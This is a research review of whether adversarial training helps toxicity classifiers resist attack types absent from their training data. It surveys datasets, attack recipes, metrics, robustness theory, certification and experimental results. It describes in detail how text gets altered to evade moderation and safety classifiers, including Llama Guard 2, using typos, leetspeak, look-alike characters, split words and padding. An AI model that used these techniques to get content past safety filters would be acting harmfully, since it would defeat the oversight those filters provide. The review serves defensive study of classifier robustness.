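# Whether adversarially trained toxicity classifiers resist attack types absent from their training data

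## Toxicity classifiers, the attacks on them, and what "unseen" can mean

A toxicity classifier is a model that labels text as toxic or benign. "Toxic" usually covers insults, threats, harassment and hate speech, though the boundary depends on who labelled the training data. Websites use these classifiers to hide comments or send them to moderators, and AI developers use them to filter training data. People attack a classifier by changing the wording of abusive text until it is labelled benign. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers collect texts that fool the classifier, label them correctly and retrain the classifier on them. This tends to help against the attacks in the new training data. It is harder to establish whether it helps against unseen attacks, partly because researchers disagree about how different an attack must be to count as unseen.

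Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. The score's meaning depends on the training. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) trained some of its models on the share of annotators who saw a personal attack in a comment, so a score of 0.7 from these models predicts that seven readers in ten would see one. Researchers have often attacked Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

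### From word lists to transformers

The simplest detector is a list of banned words. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected tweets containing terms from a crowd-sourced hate lexicon and paid people to label them. Only 5% of these tweets were labeled hate speech by a majority of their readers. The team then trained a logistic regression, which adds up weights for the words and short phrases in a tweet. It misclassified almost 40% of the hateful tweets, and those it labeled harmless mostly contained no slurs or curse words.

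A word-based model has a fixed vocabulary. If "idiot" is in it and "idiiot" isn't, the model treats the misspelling as a generic unknown word. Character-based models count short runs of letters instead, and "idiiot" still shares "idi" and "iot" with "idiot". Wulczyn and colleagues found that character-based models beat word-based ones on Wikipedia comments, and suspected this was because they tolerate odd spelling.

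Later work mostly uses transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of general text and then fine-tune on labelled comments. These models break rare words into fragments and take the surrounding sentence into account. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and still flipped between 33% and 69% of the verdicts. They also attacked Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe".

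### The common datasets

Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in only 0.9% of a random sample of Wikipedia discussion comments. To get enough examples, they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. At least ten people labelled each of the resulting 115,737 comments, 11.7% of which were attacks. Jigsaw later released a larger set of Wikipedia comments for a public contest. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 159,571 training and 63,978 test comments in this set, with one label for toxicity and five for subtypes such as threats and insults.

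A second dataset is also called "Jigsaw". TensorFlow describes it as comments that readers left on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) describes its Jigsaw data as Wikipedia comments but counts 1.48 million training texts, about nine times as many as the Wikipedia set has, so the data more likely came from the news sites.

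Each of the 24,802 Davidson tweets is labeled as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. About three quarters are in the offensive group, which studies classify differently. Bespalov and colleagues count these tweets as toxic. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) also tested classifiers on a version of the data that counts them as benign. Flagging the same offensive tweet can therefore be correct in one study and a false positive in another.

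ToxiGen is a dataset of about 250,000 statements about 13 minority groups, all generated by the language model GPT-3. Much of its hate is subtle. *HateCheck* (2020) is a suite of 3,728 short English test cases in 29 categories that each test one ability, such as handling negation or missing letters.

### Perturbation families

An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered or written so that the classifier misclassifies it while people still read it correctly. A perturbation family is a group of similar alterations. The invented examples below all start from "You are a complete idiot."

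| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Typos | You are a complete idoit. |
| Number-for-letter spelling ("leetspeak") | You are a complete 1d10t. |
| Look-alike characters | You are a complete idiоt. (the "o" is Cyrillic) |
| Split or joined words | You are a complete id iot. / Youareacompleteidiot. |
| Added harmless words | You are a complete idiot. garden love Tuesday |
| Synonym swaps | You are a complete dunce. |
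| Rewritten or implicit | Your parents must be glad they had a second try. |

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), also has a category for mixed attacks. Mixed attacks are easy to make. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025), for example, combines leetspeak with underscores or with invisible zero-width spaces.

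The attack families work in different ways. Gröndahl and colleagues generated typos by swapping letters inside a word, leaving the first and last letters in place because readers recover more easily from interior swaps. Joining all the words leaves a word-based model with a single unknown token, while a character-based model loses only the spaces. Adding words exploits an asymmetry in the task, since friendly words don't necessarily make a hateful message friendly, whereas hateful words do make a friendly message hateful. A spell-checker doesn't help against implicit hate, because there is no disguised word to restore.

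The boundaries between attack families are partly a matter of judgment. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put number substitutions and foreign look-alike letters in one category because both rely on visual resemblance, while the table above lists them separately. If a classifier is trained on one and tested on the other, the test attack therefore counts as unseen under the table's categories but not under theirs. Korean also allows disguises with no close English counterpart, because its letters combine into syllable blocks that a writer can alter piece by piece.

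### Attack recipes and adversarial training

Most experiments automate the alterations with an attack recipe, which combines a goal, a set of permitted alterations, limits on them and a search method. ToxicTrap, the recipe that Bespalov and colleagues recommend, aims to make a classifier label a text benign after correctly labeling it toxic. In outline, the program replaces each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and ranks the words by how much the benign score changes. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries typos, look-alike letters and up to 20 near-synonyms for each word. The program stops when the label changes to benign or when it reaches its limit of altering 10% of the words.

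A part-of-speech check and a measure of sentence similarity are supposed to preserve the meaning, but they don't always do so. In one variant of the recipe, the program replaced a homophobic slur with "wolf". The classifier then seems right to label the altered phrase benign, but the experiment counts this as a successful attack.

Adversarial training takes the products of such attacks and feeds them back:

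1. Developers train a classifier on ordinary labelled text.
2. They attack it, or take altered texts from somewhere else.
3. They give each altered text its correct label. With automatic attacks this usually means copying the label of the original, so the "wolf" problem puts wrong labels into the training data.
4. They add the altered texts to the ordinary ones and train again, sometimes going back to step 2 afterwards.

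The simplest version of adversarial training adds a fixed set of altered texts to the training data. Gröndahl and colleagues doubled their training data by adding one altered copy of every text, hateful or ordinary. Altering the ordinary texts too is sensible because, if every misspelt training text is toxic, the classifier can learn to treat misspelling as a sign of toxicity and start flagging friendly messages full of typos. Lee and colleagues likewise disguised both the toxic and the neutral sentence in each pair. Bespalov and colleagues attacked only toxic texts, and mainly compared training on a single attack recipe with training on five at once.

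Another approach alters the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a transformer uses to represent word fragments, instead of altering the text. Developers can shift these vectors slightly in the direction that raises the model's error fastest, then train the model on the shifted versions. This doesn't require a list of known tricks, but the shifted vectors may not correspond to anything a person could type. Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared this approach with ordinary augmentation.

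In the most laborious approach, human writers try to fool the current classifier. Other people check the labels, developers retrain the classifier, and the next round of writers tries to fool the retrained model. Writers can produce indirect insults, which word-by-word attack recipes are poorly suited to finding.

### Five meanings of "unseen"

Chai and colleagues write that adversarial training mostly protects a model against attacks from its training. Bespalov and colleagues report that their retrained classifier also resisted an attack it had not seen. Both statements can be true, because "unseen" can refer to any of the following:

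1. *Held-out examples.* The test texts are new, but the same recipes altered them.
2. *A held-out recipe.* The test attack recombines alterations or search methods that were already partly present in training.
3. *A held-out family.* The kind of alteration did not occur in training at all, as when developers train on typos and test on synonyms.
4. *New writers, platforms or targets of hate.* The texts come from different people or a different site, or attack a group that the training data did not cover.
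5. *An adaptive attack.* The attacker designs or reruns the attack against the retrained model and uses its responses.

These run roughly from easier to harder. The order isn't strict, because an adaptive attack is defined by what the attacker can do and may use an old attack family. The opposite of an adaptive attack is a static test, which uses adversarial examples created before the defended model. Alsmadi and colleagues draw a related distinction between white-box attackers, who can inspect the model's internals, and black-box attackers, who see only inputs and outputs. Even black-box attackers can first test texts on a local imitation of the detector. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) re-examines attacks that train such an imitation, alter texts until it no longer flags them, and then try those texts on the real detector.

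Much of the published evidence tests only the weakest sense of "unseen", in which a familiar attack is applied to new texts. Lee and colleagues split their sentences into training and test sets but disguised both with the same rules. Gröndahl and colleagues also tested each retrained classifier on the attack it had trained on. Their leetspeak algorithm always makes the same substitutions, so a word that appears in both the training and the test data is disguised identically in both. Furniturewala and Zubiaga write of the need for defences that generalise across unseen attacks. Their own defence switches off parts of the network that the attack exploits. To check whether it generalises, they chose those parts using half of the attacked texts and tested the defence on the other half, but the same attack had produced both halves.

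The test by Bespalov and colleagues is a step higher. They trained on five recipes and tested with ToxicTrap, but one of the five already used inserted, deleted and swapped letters, look-alike characters, and synonyms from the same word list that ToxicTrap draws on. Mainly the way of ranking words and the exact combination were new, so ToxicTrap is a held-out recipe. They themselves suggest that an unseen attack may share underlying patterns with the ones in training. However, they ran ToxicTrap afresh against the retrained model, which made the attack adaptive and the test more demanding than a static one.

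*HateCheck* is useful for judging such distances. *Checking HateCheck* (2022), which studies models trained on HateCheck's test cases, sorts the 29 tests into 11 classes. Leetspeak and missing letters are both spelling variations, while hate expressed through negation is in another class. Leetspeak is much closer than negation to what a classifier trained on missing letters has seen.

Chai and colleagues set the most demanding standard. They define the generalizability of a detector $D$ as its worst performance over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all possible text attacks:

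$$\mathrm{Gen}(D) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} P(D, a)$$

Here $P(D,a)$ is the detector's performance under attack $a$. No experiment can measure the detector's worst performance over $\mathcal{A}$, because $\mathcal{A}$ includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. Tests can only show that this worst performance is no higher than the lowest result so far.

### Measuring success and false alarms

Suppose a test set has 100 toxic and 900 benign texts. A classifier flags 80 of the toxic ones and 45 of the benign ones. Its recall, the share of toxic texts it flags, is 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of benign texts it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.71 here. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (80%) and the share of benign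 texts passed (95%), or 87.5%.

Now an attacker alters the 80 toxic texts that the classifier caught, and 60 of them evade detection. The attack success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall under attack is 20 out of 100, or 20%, because recall also counts the 20 toxic texts that the classifier missed before the attack.

| | Classifier above | Flags everything | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 100% | 0% |
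| False alarm rate | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 10% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Attack success rate | 75% | 0% | no caught texts to attack |

Plain accuracy makes a classifier look better than it is when toxic texts are rare. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's Jigsaw models reached 93–95% on a natural mix with 7.9% toxic texts, where a model that flagged nothing would have scored 92%. The same models scored 78–80% on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts.

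Attack success rates need the same care, because studies count different things. Bespalov and colleagues count only toxic texts that the classifier labels benign after the attack, while Furniturewala and Zubiaga count label flips in both directions. Their Jigsaw attack set had 583 toxic texts, and the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 4,443 of the successes were benign texts that the model labeled toxic after the attack. Such flips are a real weakness, but they don't let toxic text past the classifier.

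The middle column of the table shows a problem with the narrower count. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the text benign, so a classifier that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero. Lowering the threshold makes any classifier flag more texts, and adversarial training can do the same if the model becomes more likely to flag anything that looks odd. A drop in attack success from 75% to 30% is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, preferably measured on benign texts with the same typos and symbols as well as on clean ones.

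## Why robustness might or might not carry over: the theoretical arguments

### What adversarial training optimises

The standard mathematical description of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked with images. It combines a maximum and a minimum:

$$W_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

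$$\min_{\theta} \rho(\theta) \quad \text{with} \quad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[W_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An example $x$ and its correct label $y$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The attacker can make any alteration $\delta$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$. For text, $x+\delta$ means the comment $x$ after the edit $\delta$. The loss $L$ is high when the model is confidently wrong. The maximum, $W_\theta(x,y)$, is the highest loss the attacker can cause on an example with a permitted alteration. The developer chooses $\theta$ to minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

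If $\rho(\theta)$ is close to zero, almost no alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model, but this implies nothing about alterations outside $\mathcal{S}$. Two classifiers could give the same scores as each other to every comment, with or without swapped letters, while one catches every toxic comment with its spaces removed and the other catches none. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only letter swaps, both have the same $\rho(\theta)$, so the objective does not favour the better classifier. Any robustness outside $\mathcal{S}$ has to come from how the model happens to generalise.

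The guarantee is also hard to obtain inside $\mathcal{S}$, because it depends on finding the alteration that maximizes the loss. Developers usually use an imperfect search, and the simplest kind of augmentation instead applies one random alteration to each text. A classifier can have a low loss on random alterations and still have a high loss on the worst one.

The five meanings of "unseen" concern different parts of the formula. Held-out examples are new draws from $\mathcal{D}$, while new writers, platforms and targets of hate change $\mathcal{D}$. A held-out attack recipe mostly searches the same $\mathcal{S}$ in another way, while a held-out attack family uses perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$. An adaptive attacker repeats the maximisation against the final $\theta$.

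### Which attacks augmentation can cover

Suppose an attacker wants to disguise "lunatics", which has eight different letters. Gröndahl and colleagues' typo generator swaps two of the six interior letters, which gives 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 misspellings. Inserting a single space gives seven spellings, and a fixed number-for-letter code gives only one, such as "lun4t1cs".

These numbers multiply across words, so a text with five such words and one swap in each has $15^5$ = 759,375 variants. An augmented training set with one altered copy of each text contains one of them.

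Augmentation can work for a simple word-based model without covering every combination of misspellings. The model adds up evidence from single words, so 15 misspellings of each word are enough, or 75 for five words. If all swaps are equally likely and a word appears $k$ times in the altered training texts, those texts will on average include a share $1-(14/15)^k$ of its misspellings. This share is 7% for one appearance, 50% for ten and 97% for fifty, so augmentation covers common insults fairly well but rare ones badly.

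There are fewer ways to split a word with a space, but the resulting fragments can be harmless words. For example, "Luna tics" contains "tics", and a model that learns to treat "tics" as toxic will produce false alarms.

| Alteration | Variants of a five-word comment | What a word-based model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number-for-letter code | 1 | One new spelling per word |
| One space inside each word | 16,807 | Up to 14 fragments per word |
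| One interior swap in each word | 759,375 | 15 new spellings per word |
| Ten words added from a list of 1,000 | $10^{30}$ | That 1,000 common words mean little |
| All spaces removed | 1 | A new token for every comment |

The last two rows show that the number of variants is a poor guide to whether augmentation works. Adding words allows an enormous number of texts, but the same 1,000 words recur, and the model can learn to give them little weight. Removing the spaces allows only one variant of each comment, but "youareallcompletelunatics" is a token that will almost certainly never recur. As Gröndahl and colleagues point out, training on it can help only if someone posts exactly the same comment. Augmentation works when the model has a manageable number of separate things to learn and each recurs in the training data.

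### How tokenization changes the count

A character-based model can apply what it learns from one misspelling to others. "Lunaitcs" keeps four of the seven letter pairs in "lunatics", and other misspellings keep some of the same pairs. Look-alike characters are harder because a Cyrillic "а" makes every character sequence containing it new to the model, unless the training data included such letters.

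Subword models such as BERT fall between word-based and character-based models. They can represent "lunaitcs", but they might break it into "luna", "it" and "cs", fragments that usually have nothing to do with insults. A comment whose words are joined together also becomes a series of known fragments, though the breaks may fall in the wrong places. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, argue that the same kind of letter swap changes the fragments of different words in different ways. The altered training texts may then contain no reliable pattern for the model to learn. This would make learning harder, but a model with enough examples and context might still learn to read the fragments together.

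Attackers can also change their vocabulary. Developers often create training noise by disguising words from a list of toxic terms, and Kurita and colleagues object that an adversary can easily use other terms. Memorising dozens of spellings of "idiot" doesn't teach a model to recognise an insult that wasn't on the list. Attackers can even use correctly spelled words as stand-ins, such as "duck" for an obscenity. The model then has no misspelling to correct and has to infer the intended meaning from the rest of the sentence.

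### Reasons to expect transfer

The case for transfer is strongest when a new recipe uses only alterations in $\mathcal{S}$, the set used in training. If a classifier withstands the worst alteration in $\mathcal{S}$, no recipe limited to $\mathcal{S}$ can beat it. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that a good search gets close to the worst case. They started a gradient-based attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a model trained to resist this attack would resist any other that relies on gradients. The conjecture is less convincing for text, where an attacker has to replace one word with another and a search can easily miss the best combination.

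Transfer between families also requires that different alterations exploit the same weakness. Bespalov and colleagues suggested this shared-pattern hypothesis to explain their ToxicTrap result.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga found a possible common weak point in transformers' attention heads, small components that control how much each part of a text influences the others. The BERT and RoBERTa models they tested had 144 heads each. They switched off one head at a time and measured how many attacked texts the model then classified correctly. BERT's most damaging head was the same whether the model was trained on Jigsaw comments or on ToxiGen, and RoBERTa also had one head that ranked first on both datasets. Switching off RoBERTa's head raised its accuracy on attacked texts by 70 percentage points on Jigsaw and 24 on ToxiGen.

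This may not reflect a shared flaw. All the attacked texts came from one kind of attack, token substitution, so the experiment can't show that different attack families exploit the same head. The Jigsaw gains may also come from a general shift towards predicting "benign". At least 88% of the successful attacks on BERT were the benign-to-toxic flips described earlier, so a model that called everything benign would have classified at least 88% of the attacked texts correctly. Switching off BERT's worst head achieved only 51%. RoBERTa's head also seems to shift predictions towards "toxic" after training on Jigsaw and towards "non-toxic" after training on ToxiGen, so the two trained models may have different flaws even though the head is in the same place.

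Robustness might also carry over because the model learns to use context. If the training texts often disguise the insult, the model has to rely on the surrounding words, such as "You are a complete". It could then catch an insult disguised in a way that was absent from its training data. However, it could also flag a misspelled compliment such as "You are a complete genuis", and it would have no context to use in a one-word comment.

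### Reasons to doubt it

The model may just memorise the noise it was trained on. Kurita and colleagues cite a machine-translation experiment by Belinkov and Bisk, in which training on artificial noise helped against similar noise but not against natural errors. If robustness doesn't carry over from artificial typos to real ones, there is little reason to expect it to carry over from typos to synonyms.

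An adversarially trained classifier can seem to resist new types of attack when it has only become more likely to label text toxic. If it flags any text with odd tokens, fewer attacks that use split words, look-alike letters or other methods absent from its training data will succeed, even though it hasn't recognised any of the disguised words.

Retraining can raise false alarms. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga added attacked texts to RoBERTa's training data, its accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw comments fell from 94.5% to 83.6%. Even if the retrained model missed every toxic comment (7.9% of the total), it must have flagged at least 9% of the benign comments, whereas the original model flagged at most 6%. Retraining does not always have this effect, since it did not reduce accuracy on ToxiGen.

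### Trade-offs between types of attack

Training against one attack can also make a model more vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this is unavoidable in one simple setting. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0 \geq 1/2$. Another $d$ weak features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some positive constant $\alpha$. Each weak feature alone barely helps predict $y$, but together they can be informative.

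One attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$ (an $\ell_\infty$ attack). Another can change the features by a total of up to 2 (an $\ell_1$ attack), which is enough to flip the strong feature. By the theorem, any classifier's error rates under these two attacks average at least 1/2, so none does better on average than always giving the same answer.

To see why, suppose we flip the strong feature of a positive example and raise all the weak features of a negative example by $2\eta$. The two altered examples follow the same distribution, so whichever label the classifier prefers, it will be wrong about one of the two classes.

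The theorem's setting only partly resembles toxic text. A slur is like the strong feature, and the tone of the surrounding words is like the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the slur fails when someone disguises it, and one that relies on tone fails when someone adds friendly words. But the attacks in the theorem destroy the information that separates the two classes, whereas people still recognise a well-disguised comment as toxic. Human readers can withstand both attacks, so the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that can. Tramèr and Boneh also warn that their distribution is much simpler than real data.

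The trade-off was milder in experiments on small photographs. A model trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and one trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks kept 66.2% under that one. When the attacker could pick the worse attack for each image, a model trained on both kept 61.1%, far more than the 16.4% kept by the model trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

A model that resists two attacks separately does not always resist a mixture of them. A handwritten-digit classifier trained on both pixel noise and small rotations kept 83.8% accuracy against the worse of the two, but 62.6% against blends of them. A toxicity classifier trained on typos and on split words might have similar trouble with comments that contain both.

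Tramèr and Boneh also describe a case in which robustness only appeared to transfer. A digit classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise seemed to resist other kinds of noise because the gradients that the test attacks followed had become useless. Attacks that didn't need gradients broke the model. A text attack that ranks words by changes in the score could fail for similar reasons, so the failure of an unseen attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust.

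### Certified robustness

Certification replaces attack tests with a proof that no change from a specified set can alter the classifier's label for a given text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) did this for film reviews in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Their attacker could replace every word at once, each with one of up to eight similar words, provided that a language model didn't assign the result a much lower probability. The median review had $10^{31}$ permitted variants.

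Nobody can test that many, so the program calculates with ranges. For each word, it finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of the original and all its permitted substitutes. It then calculates the range of values each layer of the network could produce. Suppose the final score is $2a-b$, where $a$ lies between 0.5 and 0.8 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.4. The score must then lie between 0.6 and 1.5, so if positive scores mean "toxic", no permitted substitution can make the network classify the text as benign.

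Jia and colleagues trained models to keep these ranges narrow. For 74.2% of test reviews, their best model provably classified every variant correctly. The same type of model, trained with four randomly altered copies of each review, classified only 35.2% correctly under an automatic attack. This supports the earlier point that training on random alterations is a poor substitute for training on the worst case. Certified training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

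The proof doesn't apply outside the declared set because the boxes contain only the listed substitutes. The box for "idiot" doesn't include the vector for "1d10t", and "id iot" adds a word, which the method doesn't allow for. The classifier may still handle either correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

The later paper *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) covers a different set of changes, namely any insertion, deletion or replacement of characters, up to a fixed number of edits. Its method calculates the most that one edit can change the gap between the scores of the top two labels. If the gap is 2.6 and an edit can change it by at most 1, two edits cannot change the verdict. On news articles, the method certified 38.8% of verdicts against one edit and 13.9% against two. Two edits are enough to swap two letters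 or insert two spaces, but removing the spaces from a six-word comment takes five.

These certificates apply to small convolutional networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that their method does not cover tokenizers or transformers, partly because a transformer has no overall limit on how much a small change can affect its output. The ranges that Jia and colleagues used also fail for BERT because they widen exponentially with the number of layers, according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022). *AdaptDel* (2025) instead bases its certificates on randomly deleting parts of the text, but these also cover only up to a fixed number of edits.

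Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, applied certification to toxicity detection. They trained a small transformer to place related toxic terms close together, then tried to prove that swapping nearby terms couldn't change its classification. They succeeded for half of 50 test sentences. They left out BERT because verifying it was impractical. They also note that experts would have to keep the word lists up to date, so new insults are a problem for this method too.

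A classifier that gives every text the same label can be certified robust, just as it can have a low attack success rate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had this problem when they heavily penalised sensitivity to edits during training. One model had 56.2% accuracy and nearly all its correct verdicts were certified, but giving every text the same label would have scored 55.7%.

### Predictions

The arguments above lead to several predictions that experiments can test:

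1. Augmentation should help word-based models a lot against fixed number-for-letter codes, less against random swaps and splits, and hardly at all against joined comments. Character-based models should lose less to most of these attacks in the first place.
2. If models memorise disguised words, the gains should shrink when the test contains different insults.
3. If attacks share patterns, training on one family should reduce the success of another without more false alarms on benign texts altered in the same way. If the model has only shifted towards "toxic", those false alarms should rise.
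4. If the model has learned to use context, it should improve more on long comments than on short ones, and adding friendly words may become a better attack.
5. A classifier that resists two families separately may still fail when an attacker combines them.
6. Gains on a fixed set of altered texts should shrink when someone reruns the attack against the retrained model, because the training examples probably didn't include the worst cases.

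## Experiments with fixed sets of altered text

The easiest way to test a retrained classifier is to alter a set of test comments once and compare the classifier's scores on them before and after retraining. These tests are static because nobody searches the retrained model for new weaknesses. They can still show whether robustness carries over between attack families if researchers train on one kind of alteration and test on another. Few have done this, and most have trained and tested on the same alterations, which mainly measures how well a model learns to handle an alteration from examples of it.

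### Training and testing on the same alteration

Gröndahl and colleagues made 42 such comparisons in 2018, testing six attacks on each of seven classifiers. Two of the attacks misspelled words, two changed the spacing, and two added between 10 and 50 harmless words to the end of the text. The researchers defended each classifier against each attack by retraining it on that same attack.

The table gives the results for two of the seven models. One, trained on tweets, is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word. The other, trained on Wikipedia comments, is a logistic regression that uses counts of character sequences up to five long. The scores are F1 on hateful texts. Without an attack, the LSTM scored 0.70 and the character-based model 0.75.

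| Attack | LSTM, attacked | LSTM, retrained | Character-based, attacked | Character-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-for-letter spelling | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Typos | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Space inside each word | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common English words added | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Words from non-hateful texts added | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

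The LSTM results fit the counting argument from the previous section. Retraining fully restored the LSTM's score on the number-for-letter code, restored most of it on typos and split words, and did not help on joined comments. The same happened to all five word-based classifiers, none of which scored above 0.02 on joined comments.

The character-based model never scored below 0.47, and it learned to classify comments with joined words as accurately as ordinary ones. Gröndahl and colleagues also tried deleting all spaces from both the training and the test texts, and the model then scored 0.74. A spell-checker protected the LSTM against typos about as well as retraining did (0.67 against 0.66), but it was much worse than retraining for one of the other networks.

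Retraining can also make a classifier perform worse. A word-based logistic regression trained on the Davidson tweets scored 0.50 without an attack and 0.45 when the attacker added words from non-hateful texts. After retraining against this attack, it scored 0.30. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the drop to imbalanced data. So few of these tweets are hateful that nearly all the training texts with added words were non-hateful, and the model could learn to treat the added words as a sign that a text was harmless.

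They altered only the hateful test texts, so although F1 reflects false alarms on ordinary texts, the scores don't show whether the retrained classifiers would flag a friendly message with typos. The most damaging attack, which removed all spaces and added the word "love", brought every word-based classifier's score to about zero. They tried it only on classifiers they hadn't retrained, so it's unknown whether training on the two alterations separately would have helped against both together.

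### Random disguises for a list of insults

Kurita and colleagues built a more varied attack that an ordinary user could imitate without access to the classifier. They trained a simple model on a large public set of comments and used it to pick the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity. Their program disguises each of these words in a comment by scrambling its interior letters, swapping some letters for look-alikes, or replacing it with a similarly spelled word, choosing among the three at random. It also copies harmless stretches of the comment to the end, to dilute the insult. Ten readers rated the toxicity of original and altered comments, and the two sets of ratings did not differ significantly.

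BERT detected 91.4% of the toxic Wikipedia comments before the attack and 60.4% after it. Retraining on text with the same kinds of noise raised this to 76.5%, recovering about half of the loss. On a smaller dataset of tweets, recall fell from 72.1% to 34.2%, and retraining raised it to only 44.6%. The tweet classifier had about 13,000 training texts, compared with 159,000 for the Wikipedia one, so its training data contained far fewer altered forms of each insult. That may be why it recovered less, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

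The published scores also make it possible to work out what happened to false alarms. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the precision:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

On altered Wikipedia comments, BERT's recall rose from 0.604 to 0.765 after retraining, and its F1 rose from 0.596 to 0.614. These scores imply that precision fell from 59% to 51%. With 9.5% of the comments toxic, this means the share of non-toxic comments wrongly flagged rose from about 4.4% to 7.6% on altered text. On unaltered text, that share rose from about 7.9% to 9.1%, and recall fell by one percentage point.

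Part of the gain in recall therefore came from flagging more comments of every kind, but retraining also made BERT better at telling disguised insults from benign text. Kurita and colleagues report that its AUC on altered comments rose from 0.901 to 0.940. The AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random benign one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so a classifier can't raise it just by flagging more comments.

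Kurita and colleagues then tested the two halves of the attack separately. Disguised words alone reduced BERT's recall to 60.8%, and copied harmless text alone reduced it only to 88.2%. Retraining raised these figures to 69.7% and 90.4%, but each retrained model was tested only on the type of attack it had trained on. Gröndahl and colleagues also didn't train a model on one type of attack and test it on another. Kurita and colleagues could have done this without a new model or new data, because they already had a BERT trained only on disguised words and a test set with only copied text.

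### Changing how the model reads words

The character-based classifiers suggest that representing spelling better might also make a model more robust, without adding more disguised examples. Kurita and colleagues tried this with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to predict the original words in a sentence from their disguised versions. It represents each word using its characters and the surrounding words. They trained it on web pages and comments with noise in 70% of the words, then passed its internal representation of each comment to a toxicity classifier.

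Without adversarial training of the classifier, this system caught 64.2% of the toxic comments with disguised words, compared with BERT's 60.8%. It did worse than BERT on copied harmless text (81.0% against 88.2%). The denoiser was trained on the same types of disguise used in the test, so these results are not evidence about unseen attack families. Its training covered words of all kinds, not just a list of insults, so it might cope better when attackers change their vocabulary, but this is untested because the test used only the original list.

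Averaging the scores of BERT and the denoising system worked better than using either alone. When both had trained on noisy text, the average had a recall of 79.9% and a precision of 52%, so it caught more toxic text than the retrained BERT without more false alarms per correct detection. Without adversarial training, averaging raised recall from about 60% to 72.5%, but precision fell from BERT's 59% to 50%, and the AUC was 0.921, hardly better than the denoising system's 0.918. Most of that gain in recall seems to come from flagging more text.

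Mou, Ye and Lee (2020), in *SWE2*, trained their classifier without any altered text. Their system picks out the most emotionally loaded word in a tweet and represents it by its letters and predicted pronunciation, while other parts of the network process the words around it. To test it, they deleted a letter, swapped two letters or substituted a similar character in one word of every test tweet, hateful or not. The system's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.1%. The best competing classifier fell from 95.7% to 84.1%, close to the 83.3% it would have scored by flagging nothing.

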